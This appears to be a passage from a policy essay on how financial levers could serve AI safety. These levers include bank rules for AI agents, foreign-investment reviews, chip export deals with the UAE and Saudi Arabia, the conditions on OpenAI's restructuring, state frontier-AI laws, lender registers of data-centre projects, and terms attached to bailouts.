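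Britain may eventually write rules for AI agents. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank was already testing whether AI agents might herd by making the same trades at once (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). By June, Breeden had signalled that agents would need their own rules, saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human approve every action was unlikely to be realistic (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*).

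If regulators let banks use only AI agents that the banks could show to be under control, laboratories that wanted to sell to banks would have to supply the evidence. This might do more for safety than a capital rule, but it would cover only the products that banks buy, and a laboratory could still run a much less controllable model internally.

### Reviews of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can set terms for a foreign purchase that threatens national security, or recommend that the president block it. It can also review a small stake in a sensitive technology company if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to technical secrets. A sovereign fund that buys shares with none of these rights can usually avoid a review, so the committee has little power over passive investment from the Gulf. The committee's terms can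 protect models from theft or foreign interference, but they don't normally deal with how a model behaves.

The United States also restricts some outbound investment. Since January 2025 it has banned Americans from funding certain Chinese AI companies, including those that develop a system trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. The ban is meant to slow a rival, but it shows that a government can base a financing rule on the amount of computing used in training.

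### Chips in exchange for investment

In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. News reports at the time said the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Abu Dhabi company G42. In return, the UAE promised to fund American data centres at least as large as those it built at home, and to tighten its rules against passing American technology to other countries.

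The US government has released the chips in stages. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The same week, Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States and raised its investment pledge. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, G42's allowance would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. American officials therefore kept most of their leverage for later licences.

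The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announced terms are meant to stop chips or technology from reaching countries such as China, but they don't require anybody to test a model for dangerous behaviour. An earlier private deal came closer to such a requirement. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies gave both governments a binding assurance that they would follow best practice for "secure, trusted, and responsible" AI development and deployment.

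Export licences are probably the strongest of the powers in the table, because a data centre campus can't run AI without chips. Yet the United States has used them partly to increase construction. If the UAE keeps its promise, each gigawatt built in Abu Dhabi will bring investment for another in America. A safety condition would be fairly simple to draft. A licence could, for example, require an outside evaluation of any frontier model trained on the chips. But American officials would have to want this enough to risk losing some of the investment, or losing some chip sales to Chinese competitors.

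### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The clearest case of a government getting safety terms out of a financing came from two state attorneys general. OpenAI started as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. Before it could restructure in October 2025, it needed Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California not to object. They agreed after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

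- On safety and security, directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can demand safeguards and stop a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards for release.
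- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings as an observer.
- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors who are not on the company's board.
- OpenAI must warn Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

California also obtained promises that OpenAI would work to reduce risks to teenagers and stay in the state.

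SoftBank's deadline strengthened the attorneys general's position. OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it missed the deadline, so it had a strong reason to accept their terms.

The effect of the conditions depends on people close to OpenAI. Nearly all the foundation's directors were also on the company's board when it restructured, and two independent directors are still a small minority. Stopping a release may also be too late if a model is already dangerous when OpenAI uses it internally. The attorneys general could not easily impose similar conditions on Anthropic or Google, which were never charities.

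### What state AI laws could tell investors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

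Shareholders won't automatically see everything developers report. California keeps individual incident reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. New York assigned oversight of developers to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Officials who read about AI incidents will therefore work in the same department as those who check whether an insurer has lent too much to data centres, but they may not be free to share the details.

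A lender can ask for more information than the public gets. A loan contract could require a laboratory to give its lenders the full Illinois audit and to tell them when it reports an incident. This would spare lenders the cost of a separate audit, which was one of the weaknesses of the safety covenant in the previous section.

Tying a loan's interest rate to compliance could also make the laws much harder to ignore. A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million. If the same violation raised the interest on a $10 billion loan by one percentage point, it would cost $100 million a year. But raising the rate after an incident would give the laboratory a reason not to classify a worrying event as an incident. Lenders would do better to charge extra for late reports, missing audits and unrepaired faults.

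Published frameworks also give shareholders of a listed laboratory a standard to hold it to. If Anthropic's managers said they were following a safety policy when they weren't, and the shares fell once the truth came out, investors could sue for securities fraud. They would have to show that the statement was materially false and that the managers knew this or were reckless, which is hard when a policy uses words like "appropriate".

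### Using lenders' records to track large computing projects

Lenders know a lot about the projects they finance, including the site, the equipment and the tenant's contract. American lenders who take chips as collateral normally file a public notice, though it may describe the collateral only as "all assets".

A government could collect these records in a single confidential register. For each project, lenders would report the location, the electrical capacity, the number and type of chips, the tenant and the expected opening date. Officials would learn of large projects a year or more before they opened, and could ask the tenants what they planned to train. The register would extend earlier proposals that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power.

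Financial regulators have their own reason to want such a register. A list of sites, tenants and guarantors would ease Barr's worry that investors can't tell who would bear the losses, even if nobody used it for AI safety. It also wouldn't slow construction much, because the lenders already have the information.

The register would cover developers and neoclouds better than hyperscalers. When Amazon sells an ordinary bond, the buyers lend to the whole company and never learn which site their money funds, and when Microsoft builds a campus from its own cash, there is no lender. Hyperscalers would therefore have to report separately.

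A register limited to giant campuses would also miss small sites that could still reach the threshold in California's law, which applies to developers who have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. If a chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, runs at 40 percent of that speed and uses two kilowatts, a one-gigawatt campus could reach the threshold in a little over two days and a 20-megawatt site in about four months. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the smaller site would cost only about $800 million.

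Loan documents also don't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could use the register to decide where to look, but they would need technical access to find out what was running there.

### Attaching safety terms to a rescue

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could make loans for AI infrastructure cheaper. She withdrew the remark within hours, saying OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. A few days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a 35 percent manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres.

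Investors may still expect the government to rescue them. In the $50 billion campus example, lenders who put the chance of superintelligence at 5.7 percent expect to lose about $4.7 billion on a $40 billion loan. If they think there is a 50 percent chance that the government would cover the loss, they expect to lose only $2.4 billion. The hope of a rescue works like a $2.4 billion subsidy for construction, even if the government never pays. A believable refusal to cover losses would slow spending a little.

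If a crash came, the government might rescue the lenders and let the laboratories fail. Judge expects that the Fed would face enormous pressure to support private lenders and data-centre debt, as it supported money-market funds in 2020. Judge also expects that a bailout would probably destroy what remains of the Fed's independence. Since 2010, American law has allowed the Fed to make emergency loans only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, so it could not lend to OpenAI alone.

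Governments have attached strict terms to past corporate rescues. In 2009, the US government made General Motors replace its chief executive and rewrite its business plan. In 2020, airlines that took federal payroll support had to keep their staff for several months and stop buying back shares. Governments could similarly require a laboratory that took public money to keep its safety staff, secure its models against theft and let outside evaluators in.

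Such terms are harder to impose when the money goes to a private-credit fund, which doesn't train models. The government could announce in advance that any emergency programme would accept data-centre debt only if the frontier developer using the site had passed its latest safety audit. Lenders would then have a reason to check the audit result before they lent. If this led investors to accept 0.1 percentage points less interest on $30 billion of debt, the borrower would save $30 million a year, about the cost of the audit in the earlier example.

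Publishing terms for a rescue in advance makes a rescue seem more likely, which encourages more borrowing. Waiting for the crisis to set them avoids this, but officials trying to stop a panic over a weekend are unlikely to negotiate good safety terms. They could draft the terms now and keep them private, but lenders would then have no reason to act on them beforehand.

### Should governments slow AI by restricting finance?

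Opponents of financing restrictions say the spending would shift to other buyers. Suppose a US rule stopped laboratories and neoclouds from borrowing $100 billion to buy equipment. If cash-rich companies bought $60 billion of that equipment and foreign buyers another $20 billion, total spending would fall by only $20 billion. Microsoft, which by Brill's count sold no bonds in 2026, and Anthropic, which has plenty of cash after its listing, would gain from the rule. A start-up with a more careful approach might never get built.

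Foreign governments could also supply the missing money. Chinese state banks don't answer to American regulators, and Gulf funds have little debt. But builders also need chips. As long as the United States controls exports of the best ones, it can stop much of the spending from moving to the Gulf and limit what China's builders get for their money. Export controls don't restrain rich American companies, which can buy all the chips they can find.

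A government could close that gap by limiting every project above a certain size, however its owner pays for it. But it would then be regulating AI development directly, and the financing would matter mainly as a source of information. Financing rules are more useful where a government lacks the votes for a general law but already has some power over a particular deal, as Delaware and California did.

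The effect on safety budgets is less obvious. A laboratory that loses funding may cut safety research before it cuts the products that bring in revenue, but slower progress also gives researchers more time before a given level of capability arrives. If a laboratory spends $600 million a year on safety and reaches a dangerous capability in two years, it will have spent $1.2 billion. If tighter funding cuts the budget to $480 million a year but delays the capability by a year, it will have spent $1.44 billion. A 20 percent cut does not reduce total safety spending if the time available grows by at least 25 percent, and neither does a 50 percent cut if the time at least doubles. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth of computing could double the time available, provided AI has not started to speed up its own research.

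American politics would make deliberate restrictions difficult. An August 2025 executive order directed regulators to stop banks from refusing customers because of their lawful business activities, and training a frontier model is lawful. An official who asked banks to avoid AI laboratories on safety grounds would probably end up in court.

Ordinary financial regulation has a better legal basis, and it might help safety indirectly. If regulators limit how much AI companies and their lenders borrow during the boom, a later crash should do less damage. In a bad crash, a bankrupt laboratory might dismiss its safety staff in a week, and its creditors would want to sell its models to the highest bidder.
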